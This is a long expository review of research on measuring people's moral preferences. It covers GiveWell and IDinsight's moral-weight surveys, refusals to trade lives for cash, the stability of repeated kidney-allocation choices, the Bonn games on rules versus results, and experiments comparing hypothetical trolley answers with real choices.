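GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, has to compare programs that prevent deaths with programs that give money to poor families. It does this by deciding how many people's consumption a program would have to double for a year to do as much good as preventing one death. It calls these numbers "moral weights". Until 2019 it used the median of its staff's answers. It then paid the research organization IDinsight to survey people living in poverty, and *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains what GiveWell learned.

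Between May and September 2019, interviewers surveyed 1,820 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. In one part of the survey, a choice experiment, respondents chose between two programs for their community. In a typical question, Program A would save six children under five and give $1,000 each to five families, while Program B would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Choosing A implies that the respondent values saving the sixth child more than $5,000 in cash transfers. If respondents kept choosing the program that saved more lives, the interviewer raised the number of transfers in the other program to 1,000 and then to 10,000, or $10 million in total.

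The survey also used contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something they can't currently buy. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would cut the number to 15. Respondents said how much they would pay for the medicine, in small installments if they liked. For a child under five, the average was about $204. Dividing $204 by the 5 in 1,000 reduction in risk gives about $41,000, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

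IDinsight converted the dollar figures into moral weights by dividing them by $286, its estimate of what it costs to double one very poor person's consumption for a year.

| Source of the weight | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | just under 50 | 85 |
| Contingent valuation | 143 | 118 |
| Choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

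Both methods gave higher values than GiveWell had been using, especially for young children. GiveWell raised its weights partly because of these results and partly because of separate arguments for valuing health more. It chose the same round number for all ages because it was so uncertain. The new weights made little difference to its plans for that year's funding. IDinsight says in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* that the survey led GiveWell to direct more money to health charities. Both accounts could be true, since the effect may have built up over several years.

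The choice experiment's estimates are very unreliable because so many respondents never switched. About 38% always chose the program that saved more children, no matter how much cash the other offered, 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched at some point. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24% of Kenyan respondents and 52% of Ghanaian respondents always chose to save more lives.

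#### The 2025 pilots

GiveWell paid for new pilot studies in 2025. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell explains that its moral weights depend heavily on how it treats respondents who never switch their choice. It also worried that some respondents gave answers they thought would sound virtuous.

IDinsight tried several remedies in Kenya and India. Respondents explained the questions back in their own words, rated how certain they were, took extra time to think and heard warnings meant to reduce hypothetical bias. IDinsight also asked people what others would choose and tested a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

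None of this made the answers more consistent. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents still said no number of cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child, close to the Kenyan figure from 2019. When choosing between cash and a young woman's access to family planning, nearly everyone refused to pick the cash.

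IDinsight therefore recommended keeping the 2019 contingent valuation questions for comparing lives with income. It found them easier to interpret, and the new Kenyan results were broadly similar to the old ones.

That is a reasonable practical decision, but contingent valuation may only hide the refusals. In 2019 the same respondents answered both kinds of question, so people who said that no amount of cash equals a child's life also had to say what they would pay for a medicine that slightly reduces the risk of death. They may not have seen this as putting a price on life. Getting similar results twice also doesn't show that the results are right. In an early field test, the amount people would pay only about doubled when the medicine became 30 times as effective. If that held in general, asking about the more effective medicine would have produced a value of life about one fifteenth as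 large.

### What a refusal can mean

A refusal is a response that rejects the trade-off itself. Respondents in the choice experiment had no button for this, so they refused by always choosing the lives. Someone might do that for at least three reasons.

Some people follow a firm moral rule. "Life is very important and cannot be valued using cash," a woman in Migori, Kenya, told interviewers. IDinsight also describes a 52-year-old Ghanaian farmer who said, "I will always choose for the children." Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between money and something people hold sacred. Li, an IDinsight economist who worked on the study, writes that putting a price on a life can feel repugnant but that governments sometimes have to do it, for instance when they set speed limits.

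Other respondents are protesting against the question. Redfern and colleagues found that some respondents who never switched doubted that the cash would reach the families or that the families would spend it well. We can learn little from their answers about how they would compare a life with money that reached the families and was spent well.

The rest may not have understood what they were refusing. The researchers tried to exclude such people by including a choice in which one program was better in every way than the other, and by repeating an earlier question. About 88% of respondents passed both checks. But a person who looked only at the number of lives and ignored the cash would also pass, so the checks are nearly useless for determining whether refusers understood.

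#### Telling the reasons apart

IDinsight interviewed some of its respondents in depth, and many gave reasons for refusing that sounded like moral rules. They may have made up those reasons afterwards, so it also helps to change the question and see whether the refusals disappear.

People who object only to weighing lives against money should still be willing to weigh lives against each other. In the second study by Erlandsson and colleagues, people could write zero if they thought no number would make two projects equal. Only 2.5% did so when comparing children with adults, and 1% when comparing men with women, although 14% did when comparing existing with future patients. The participants were Americans answering online, so the comparison with Ghana and Kenya is rough. Still, it suggests that people object more to weighing lives against cash than to comparing lives.

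To test for distrust, the researcher could tell a random half of respondents that an earlier program had delivered every payment and describe what families bought with the money. If fewer people in that half refused, at least some of the refusals were protests. The family planning results already suggest this. It is hard to believe that nearly everyone has an absolute rule about access to contraception while only a quarter have one about children's lives. More likely, many respondents objected to a scenario in which a young woman would have no access at all.

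Asking people to explain the question in their own words tests their understanding better than repeating the question does. In the 2025 pilots, the refusal rate stayed about the same despite this step, which suggests that misunderstanding isn't the main cause of refusals. But the evidence is limited because GiveWell planned for only 100 people in each country's full pilot.

People who sound sincere about a moral rule may still be influenced by an audience. The 2019 respondents answered face to face, and the Bonn experiment shows how much refusals can rise when people are watching. A researcher could test for this by letting a random half of the respondents answer in private. Private answers would require recorded questions and pictures, since 56% of the 2019 sample couldn't read and write.

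### What happens to the average

Suppose 100 people split as respondents did in the 2019 survey, with 38 always choosing the lives, eight always choosing the cash and 54 switching. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the switchers value a life at $40,000 on average and the eight who always choose the cash value it at zero.

If the researcher drops the refusers, the average is 54 × $40,000 / 62, or about $35,000. Counting each refuser at $10 million, the highest offer they turned down, raises the average to about $3.8 million. That figure depends almost entirely on the size of the top offer, and would have been about $400,000 if the top offer had been $1 million.

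The median is less sensitive to the number the researcher assigns to refusers, because they count as being at the top of the range whatever that number is. This works for Kenya, where 24% refused. In Ghana, 52% refused, so the median respondent is a refuser, and the survey can show only that this person's value for a life is above the highest offer.

Redfern and colleagues fitted a random-utility model to each respondent's first three choices instead of assigning numbers to the refusers. They then divided the weight of a life by the weight of a $1,000 cash transfer. People who ignore the cash push its weight towards zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. The estimated value of a child's life was about 15 transfers in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, so the combined estimate of 91 transfers, or $91,000, describes neither country. The standard error for Ghana was 1,352 transfers,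 so the Ghanaian answers barely narrow down the value.

Refusals caused a stranger result in another part of the survey, where respondents chose between saving people of different ages. So many people never chose the older group that the model gave anyone over 40 a negative value, which implies that saving them does harm. Redfern and colleagues don't believe this, because no respondent they interviewed argued for it. They interpret the negative value as a sign of a strong preference for saving the young.

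Dropping the refusers would also change whose preferences the survey represents. Kenyans made up half of the sample but would be about 62% of those who remained. If many refusers hold a sincere moral rule, excluding them means ignoring people because their convictions are strong. But including them in an average lets each of them outweigh hundreds of others. A clearer report would give the share who refused in each country, and why, next to the range of values among everyone else. A funder would then have to decide openly how much influence the refusers should have.

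## Checking whether answers stay the same across repeats and across games

Researchers can check how consistent someone's choices are by repeating a question or by testing the same value in a different situation. A person may pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose a player sends the rescuer to the child every time she sees the two burning buildings, but gives the only available kidney to a pensioner instead of a teenager. Her answer about the fire is stable, but it doesn't show that she generally puts the young first.

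### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people online which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognize.

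In one repeated pair, Patient A had an elderly dependent, had waited five years for a kidney and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain 20 years. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Patient A got the kidney 53% of the time.

Many participants dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions. On the easy pairs, they gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they departed from it 10–18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but the detailed results show about 10–14% for the four pairs that divided people. In the second study, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

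The average participant chose the same patient in 86% of the repeats. The near-even overall split (53% for Patient A) therefore came mostly from disagreement between people, rather than from individuals choosing almost at random.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair described above). Having too many features to compare wasn't the cause either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five. The difficulty of the decision mattered more. The researchers estimated each person's value weights and used them to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The random-utility model predicts this, because a small random influence can change a close decision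 but not an easy one.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and again did so more often when the decision was difficult. The first study had used the repeated pairs both to estimate the weights and to measure stability, which could have produced part of the link between difficulty and changed answers. Keswani and colleagues left those pairs out of the estimates and still found the link.

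Both teams also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether people's weights had changed. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of the same person were fitted to one session each and were therefore less accurate than the models of different people, which drew on all of their sessions. Even for an invented participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. People's weights probably did shift, but this explains only part of the disagreement between their sessions.

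### How changing answers limit a model's accuracy

Suppose a model knows Ana's usual answer to every question. If she departs from it 14% of the time on hard pairs, the model can predict at most 86% of her answers to them. If 40% of the questions are hard, and she gives her usual answer to the others 99% of the time, the model's best possible accuracy is

0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

Nine in ten of the remaining errors are on hard pairs, where Ana would be most likely to want help.

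A model that learns from a single session does worse, because the answer it recorded may not be Ana's usual one. On a hard pair, she gives her usual answer both times with probability 0.86², or 0.74, and her unusual answer both times with probability 0.14², or 0.02. Her two answers therefore match 76% of the time, so a model that copies her first answer predicts her second with 76% accuracy. Copying the majority of three answers raises the accuracy to 82%.

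So 80% accuracy on hard pairs could be close to the limit for one person and poor for another. This limit applies only to predicting what Ana will say. If she departs from her usual answer by mistake, a model that always gives her usual answer might represent her better than her own answers do on a bad day. Unstable answers also cause problems when developers use them as training labels.

### Testing people in six different games

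In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) tested whether people who put a rule before the best result in one situation also do so in others. The 593 participants, mostly students in Bonn, completed two online sessions a week apart. The researchers analyzed 548 of them after two exclusions. They left out the fastest 1%, and they left out anyone who would rather give €2 to another participant than €15 to a charity for children with cancer, since four of the games rest on the assumption that the donation is the better result.

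The trolley game used the same kind of tuberculosis donation as the Bonn experiment on image concerns. By default, the donation would save one life on average in one Indian state. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it and save three lives on average. An animation showed a skull moving along a track towards three figures, and pulling a slider sent it towards one figure instead. The choice was hypothetical for half of the participants. For the rest, each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect. The researchers carried out 23 decisions, which paid for the treatment of 265 patients and saved an estimated 53 lives.

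In each game, participants could get the better result only by doing something that a moral rule might forbid. Bénabou and colleagues call a refusal deontological and the other choice consequentialist, meaning based on an act's results.

| Game | What the better result required | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Giving €2 to someone who would then direct €20 to charity | 20% |
| Trolley | Redirecting the donation, which saves three people instead of one | 22% |
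| Group donation | Giving €2 to an outsider instead of backing a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% |
| Rule following | Walking a cartoon figure through red lights to keep more money | 37% |
| Lying | Misleading another participant, who loses €2, so that a charity gets €15 | 39% |
| Repugnant statement | Declaring "I support the destruction of the environment" so that a charity gets €15 | 44% |

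In the trolley game, 24% refused to redirect the donation when lives were at stake and 21% when the choice was hypothetical. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten percentage points. The real choices had only a 10% chance of taking effect, but a similar chance drastically changed behavior in a related experiment where participants chose between money for themselves and the donation. Real consequences may therefore matter more when people have something of their own to lose. This experiment compared different groups of people, so it can't show whether people change their minds after seeing the result of a real choice.

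#### Almost no consistency between the games

Whether a person refused in one game barely predicted what they would do in another. Choices in the trolley game had a correlation of 0.16 with choices in the lying game and at most 0.06 with those in each of the other games. The highest correlation between any two games was 0.19, between bribery and the repugnant statement, and some correlations were slightly negative.

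The number of refusals per person makes the lack of consistency even clearer. The percentages in the table imply that if the six choices had been unrelated, 9% of people would never have refused, 28% would have refused once, 55% two or three times, and 9% four or more times. The actual figures were about 10%, 27%, 50% and 10%. Almost nobody refused in five or six games, which is what a committed deontologist might have done.

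#### More consistency in sharing money

The same people also played games in which they could keep money or share it, and they were much more consistent in these. The amount they gave to charity out of €20 correlated at 0.20 to 0.65 with eight other measures of sharing. The highest correlation was with a version of the same task in which people took money from the charity instead of giving it, which is unsurprising. But less similar games were also correlated. For example, the amount people entrusted to a stranger correlated at 0.47 with the amount they paid into a common fund.

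Bénabou and colleagues also looked for a single score that best captured the variation in people's choices. For any six of the sharing measures, such a score accounted for 39–50% of the variation. For the six games about rules and results, it accounted for only 23%, compared with the 17% expected if the games were completely unrelated.

Generosity was almost unrelated to the choices in those six games. Others may trust people more for refusing the sacrifice in the trolley donation game, but those who refused gave an average of €6.50 to charity, €0.13 less than those who redirected the donation.

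#### What the questionnaires predicted

Participants also answered the ordinary trolley dilemma and several questionnaires. Answers to the ordinary dilemma had a correlation of 0.50 with choices in the tuberculosis version. The part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that asks about harming some people to help others also predicted both versions. People who approved of such harm were less likely to refuse, with a correlation of −0.43 for the ordinary dilemma and −0.29 for the tuberculosis version. (The paper's text gives −0.43 for the second, but its table of results shows otherwise.)

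Neither the ordinary dilemma nor the Oxford scale correlated above 0.15 with any of the other five games. Correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were only slightly higher, reaching 0.17 at most. Its harm and fairness scales correlated weakly with charitable giving, at 0.19 and 0.17.

### Why people's answers vary

Carelessness and random slips probably explain little of the inconsistency between games. Suppose two games tested exactly the same trait, half of the participants had it, and everyone gave the wrong answer 14% of the time. The correlation between the games would be (1 − 2 × 0.14)², or about 0.52. It would fall to 0.05 only if people gave the wrong answer about 39% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

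Answers to the two trolley dilemmas also suggest that people weren't choosing at random. Given the percentages in this study, the correlation of 0.50 between those answers means that about 18% of people answered the two versions differently, compared with about 37% if the answers had been unrelated. A separate group of 122 people played versions of the six games in which the rule and the better result favored the same option. Between 88% and 96% chose that option, so most people must have understood the games.

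But those versions were easy, and the kidney studies found that people who answer easy questions consistently can still change their answers to hard ones. Participants may have fully understood the lying game and still had no settled view about whether to lie in it. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when people form it while answering rather than recalling one they already had. Bénabou and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which people have little idea of what their preference should be and small cues sway them.

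In November 2024, Bénabou and colleagues registered a plan to test whether the difficulty of choosing causes the inconsistency. The study would let about 480 people leave each decision partly to chance, for example by giving one option a probability of 70%. If people do this much more often in the games about rules and results than in the sharing games, indecision would be a more convincing explanation. As of October 2026, no new version of the paper had reported results, and EconPapers' *Details about Luca Henkel* listed it only as a 2024 working paper.

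#### Forming a preference or getting tired

A newly formed preference is hard to recognize from choices alone. About half the participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or getting tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, which could reflect rethinking or inattention.

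*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tries to sort inconsistent answers by cause, using people's ratings of text written by AI models. Of 44 inconsistent pairs of ratings, it classes 57% as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as artifacts of the measurement. It classes all the inconsistent ratings of generic text as non-attitudes, and most of those for text involving values as constructed preferences. That pattern is plausible, but the classification depended partly on whether the content gave people any basis for a stable preference, so the method may partly explain the pattern.

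#### Whether the games test the same thing

The games may also measure different values. Someone can have a strict rule against lying but none about red lights on a screen. That person would look inconsistent in this study despite following the same principles every day.

The Unjournal, an organization that publishes evaluations of research, asked two economists to assess the paper. Both praised it but doubted it had shown that deontological preferences are unstable in general. In *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"* (2025), Capraro warned that the finding may depend on the dilemmas used. There are many deontological rules, and people could hold stable views on each one without those views being correlated. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluations, added that giving another participant €2 hardly resembles bribing an official, and that the lie seemed more like bluffing in poker.

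The trolley game has a similar problem because it resembles the switch dilemma, which is a poor measure of how much people care about moral norms. Someone who redirects the donation may still care strongly about those norms.

This is probably the largest part of the explanation, because people were fairly consistent when the story changed but the moral conflict stayed the same, as in the two trolley dilemmas. However, the study had only one game about lying and didn't repeat it, so it can't show whether participants had stable views on lying, views that varied with the context, or no settled view. Repeating that game and adding a second one about lying would help to separate these possibilities.

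The results are still strong evidence against sorting people into broad moral types from one dilemma. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway similarly argues that dilemmas can't show whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians but can help psychologists study how people make moral judgments. A narrower trait may well exist, since willingness to harm one person to save several was at least moderately consistent across the two trolley dilemmas and the Oxford scale.

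### What to do when designing a game

Repeating some pairs within a session and again on another day, with the sides and the order of the features changed, helps distinguish noise from changes of mind. If people switch their choices on 10% of pairs in both cases, the cause is probably noise. If they switch on 10% within a session but 25% after a week, some of them may have changed their minds. Easy and difficult pairs need separate switching rates, because a game full of easy pairs will make everyone look stable.

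The clearest figure to report is the switch rate, the share of repeated pairs that a person answers differently on two occasions. The share of answers that match a person's usual choice is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of repeats. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will, on average, match their usual choice 75% of the time over two or three tries and 62% of the time over ten.

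A few repeated pairs per person are enough to estimate the switch rate for a large group but not for one person. Someone who switches 20% of the time has a 26% chance of showing no switches on six repeated pairs. With 20 repeated pairs, the chance falls to about 1%. When people switch, the researcher can show them both answers and ask which they stand by and why. Their explanations may not be accurate, but they could reveal that someone misread a feature or thought of a new consideration, which the choices alone would not show.

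Before saying that someone has a general moral trait, a researcher should test it in several situations, first by changing the story while keeping the moral conflict the same, then by changing the setting more. The researcher should compare the correlation between two situations with the correlation between repeats of the same question, because noise lowers both. If repeats have a correlation of 0.5 and the two situations have a correlation of 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, so most of what is stable in people's answers carries over. If the lying game were as repeatable as the two trolley dilemmas, its correlation of 0.16 with the trolley answers would give a ratio of 0.16/0.5, or about 0.3, which would be too weak to predict whether a particular person who refuses to redirect the trolley would also refuse to lie.

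## Comparing hypothetical choices with choices that have real consequences

A person can answer a hypothetical question the same way every time and still act differently when the outcome is real. Researchers need to check separately whether the average answer shifts when a choice has consequences and whether each person's hypothetical answer predicts what that person does.

Hypothetical answers can match a group's average behaviour without predicting what each person will do, and they can rank people correctly even when the average is wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would redirect a painful shock from two strangers to one, and 60 of the 100 later do it with real strangers in front of them. If what people did had nothing to do with what they had said, about 48 of the 100 would have gone against their own answer. But if everyone keeps £5 more than they said they would when dividing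 real money, the average is wrong, yet the answers still rank people correctly from most to least generous.

A government predicting how a population will behave needs the answers to be right only on average, but a program that acts for one user needs that user's answer to be right.

### How far the average shifts

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, another person was due to receive an electric shock, and the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it. Spending the full £1 cancelled the shock. Participants kept the money they didn't spend, multiplied by up to ten in a random draw at the end. They had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock, and after each decision they watched a video of the person's hand reacting.

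The other person was working with the researchers and the videos were old recordings, so nobody suffered during the experiment. The choices still count as consequential because the participants believed the shocks were real. The researchers excluded four people who had serious doubts. On average, participants kept £12.52. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep an average of £1.53.

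Part of that gap arises because the written version offered only two options, spending the £20 to stop every shock or keeping all of it. The reported average and spread are almost exactly what would result if two people had kept everything and 24 had kept nothing. In the real task, participants could spend part of the money, and on average they spent about 37p a round. Some of them might have given up the whole £20 if the only alternative had been to give nothing.

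A second study used three hypothetical versions of the task, each more realistic than the last. One group of 63 people read a longer description. A second group of 18 worked through all 20 rounds on a computer with imaginary money. A third group of 15 also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but the money and the later shocks were still imaginary. People kept more money in each more realistic version, and the third group kept about as much as the people with real money.

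Fifteen people are too few to show that the two amounts were equal. If their answers varied about as much as those in the real task, the true difference could be around £3 in either direction, which is still much less than the original £11 gap. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from the sparse description and the all-or-nothing question rather than from the money being imaginary. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who read a scenario with little detail fall back on the rule against hurting others because nothing else in the scenario is vivid enough to outweigh it.

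*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested a dilemma in which participants had no money to gain. Students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

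Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% left the five mice to be shocked, while 34% of the 83 others who only imagined the situation said they would. So making the choice real made people more willing to shock one mouse to spare five.

The comparison has weaknesses. The paper does not describe assigning students to the two versions at random. Students in the hypothetical version had just answered ten other dilemmas, while those in the real version had answered them one or two weeks earlier. Some students in the real version also doubted the shocks. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come, though hindsight may have inflated this figure because they gave it during the debriefing, when they also learned that there were no shocks. Leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results.

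### Whether self-interest explains the shift

If hypothetical bias occurs mainly because it is easy to be generous with imaginary money, the bias should be largest when people have something of their own to lose. The trolley game with tuberculosis donations, from the last section, provides a third comparison.

| Choice | Own money at stake? | Result when imagined | Result when real |
|---|---|---|---|
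| Paying to prevent shocks, short description | Yes | Kept 8% of the money | Kept 63% |
| One mouse or five | No | 34% left the five to be shocked | 16% |
| Redirecting a donation to save three lives instead of one | No | 21% refused | 24% |

The three experiments are consistent with this pattern, but they can't establish it because their tasks and participants differed. In the mouse experiment, the students gained nothing whichever option they chose, so self-interest isn't necessary for choices to shift when the consequences are real.

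The group of 15 in Cambridge is a bigger problem for the idea. They had no more money at stake than the people who read the short description, yet they kept far more. Perhaps making the decision round by round helped them imagine how tempting the money would be. They may also have been acting out what they thought a typical participant would do. In either case, self-interest can affect a hypothetical answer if the task brings it to mind.

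A broader version of the idea is that hypothetical choices let people look good without real consequences. Other people tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice one for many, and Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets suggest that signaling this kind of trustworthiness may influence hypothetical answers more than real behavior. With real mice, a student who wanted to look principled would have had to let four more animals suffer. But refusing in the donation game also meant a real loss of human lives, and that made no clear difference. However, the people affected were in India, not in the room as the mice were.

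A better test would randomly assign participants to one of four versions of the same task, in which the choice is either real or hypothetical and the participant either does or does not have money to gain. If self-interest causes the gap, real consequences should change people's choices much more in the versions with money to gain. All four versions would need the same instructions and range of answers, or the researcher would repeat the problem with the £20.

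### Whether an answer predicts what the same person does

The students who faced the real cages had already rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten dilemmas about people. Their ratings did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button, although ratings did predict the choice among the students who only imagined the mice.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets measured both links with odds ratios. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. For each extra point of approval on the five-point scale, the odds of pressing the button were 2.14 times as high when the mice were imaginary and 1.35 times as high when they were real. At each group's average, one extra point would raise the chance of pressing from 66% to about 81% with imaginary mice, and from 84% to about 88% with real ones.

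Answers to hypothetical dilemmas may predict real choices, not only other hypothetical answers. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the original analysis never tested whether the dilemmas' link to choices about real mice differed from their link to choices about imaginary mice. They ran that test and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). Based on the published figures, the odds ratio for the real mice could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes the 2.14 for the imaginary mice.

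In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle this, and said they had designed it to test only the link with real behavior. They treat an odds ratio of 2.14 as roughly a correlation of 0.21, which would make an odds ratio of 1.35 a correlation of about 0.08. A study would need around 900 people in each group to reliably tell these correlations apart.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the researchers had used the ratings. Students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference predicted the real choice somewhat better, with an odds ratio of 1.56, but was still not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because someone who approves of both options gets the same score as someone who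 disapproves of both. That is true, but a student facing the cages also had to choose between the two options, so a measure of relative approval seems reasonable.

The original paper had gone further and presented evidence that there was no link with real behavior at all. It reported that the data favored no link by a factor of 5.6 over a range of possible links. But that range treated an odds ratio of 12 as quite plausible, and including such large effects makes "no link" look better by comparison. Plunkett and Greene used their own measure and a differently scaled calculation, and found that the data favored neither hypothesis. The link was therefore probably weak and may have been absent.

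The ratings did predict how students felt about the decision. Students who approved more of sacrifices in the dilemmas had fewer doubts, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner. This makes sense if nearly everyone found the case for pressing strong enough. With 84% making the same choice, differences in people's views would show up mainly in how hard they found the decision.

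Plunkett and Greene also argue that predicting behavior was never the main purpose of trolley problems. Psychologists compare the switch case with the footbridge case to learn about mental processes that most people share, and the comparison would be useful even if everyone gave identical answers. This is a good defense of trolley research, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use a person's answers to learn what that person values.

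#### Asking about one thing and watching another

None of the students answered a hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma and then faced the real one. Their ratings were about people dying rather than mice in pain, so a weak link between those ratings and the real choice could come from the change of topic as much as from the change to real consequences. The six games in Bonn also covered different topics, and choices in one game barely predicted choices in another.

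Hypothetical answers predict real choices better when the question closely matches the behavior. In the survey module by Falk and colleagues, the correlations between hypothetical answers and paid choices were all at least 0.34. The mouse ratings had a correlation of only about 0.21 even with a hypothetical choice about mice.

Noise in the hypothetical answers is unlikely to be the main problem. Gawronski and Ng report that when people took the CNI dilemmas twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms. But each participant in the mouse study made only one real yes-or-no choice, which is a crude measure of a person's preferences.

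### Real shocks to real people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which 794 people made a real choice about who would receive a painful shock. As Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas. In one, a general had to decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, participants entered a room where three people who had agreed to take part sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a real shock, painful but safe, unless the participant redirected it to the third.

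This time the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the answers were only a rough guide to what someone would do.

In the first study, some participants had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, while others could act from a distance. The difference had no significant effect. Even at close range, participants were redirecting a harm that already threatened someone, as the bystander at the switch does. Far fewer people accept pushing a man off a footbridge, but that involves using his body to stop the harm.

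The second study varied the gender of the people in the chairs and also found no significant effect on choices. Gender may matter mainly when the options are otherwise equal, as in the matching experiments, but in this study participants could also reduce the number of people hurt.

#### The second round

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain. (*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants, reports 35%.) One participant told the researchers about deliberately making the opposite choice the second time.

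Bostyn writes that people's first real decision did not predict their second, made minutes later in the same room, although two thirds chose the same option both times. If about 79% of people picked the more popular option in each round and the two rounds were unrelated, about two thirds would repeat their choice by chance alone. Hypothetical answers from two weeks earlier, by contrast, did somewhat predict the first real decision.

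The second choice was a different moral problem, though, because somebody had already been hurt. A person who believes in sharing burdens could redirect the shock in the first round and not in the second without being inconsistent, but a researcher who saw only the two button presses would probably record a change of mind.

Participants gave other reasons that the usual labels miss. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone deserved more protection than the pair. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. In a trolley study, the second reason would look like a rule against harm, although it is closer to a wish not to be involved.

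It isn't clear how much of this switching depends on real shocks. A hypothetical game could also tell players who suffered in the last round and ask them to choose again. If a third of them switched for the same reasons, the problem would be the use of one-off scenarios, which a designer could easily fix. If they didn't, that would be good evidence that seeing someone in pain prompts a concern for fairness that imagining it doesn't.

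### Trolley answers from four or five years earlier

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested whether hypothetical choices predict consequential ones over a much longer period. In the study, 301 people returned four to five years after answering six hypothetical trolley dilemmas. In the new task, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses instead of people's lives. Participants made choices in 15 scenarios with different numbers of bonuses on the two tracks. The person choosing always kept their own bonus.

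Replacing lives with money in a moral dilemma may change people's judgments less than one would expect. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* cites an earlier study in which judgments of imagined cases about lost jobs, income or property followed much the same pattern as judgments of the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

Dickinson counted people as utilitarian if they destroyed the fewest bonuses in every scenario where the numbers were unequal. Even several years later, people who had been consistently utilitarian in the old dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to be so in the new task. This comparison controlled for age, sex, generosity and cognitive reflection (the tendency to think past an answer that is intuitive but wrong).

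But some of those scenarios involved no sacrifice. If three bonuses are on the main track and none on the other, pulling the lever saves three people's money and costs nobody anything. Doing nothing in that case suggests carelessness or spite rather than respect for a rule. In the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, past utilitarians were only seven percentage points more likely to save the larger number every time, and the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.058 on a one-sided test, which can detect a link only in the expected direction).

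Dickinson also looked at people who, at least once in the new task, didn't pull the lever when pulling it would have destroyed fewer bonuses. People who had made the same kind of choice in the old dilemmas were 18 percentage points more likely to do this. Only 14 of the 301 people did it in the new task, so a few more participants could easily change the estimate. Pulling the lever when it did no good, or did harm, was not significantly linked to having done so in the old dilemmas.

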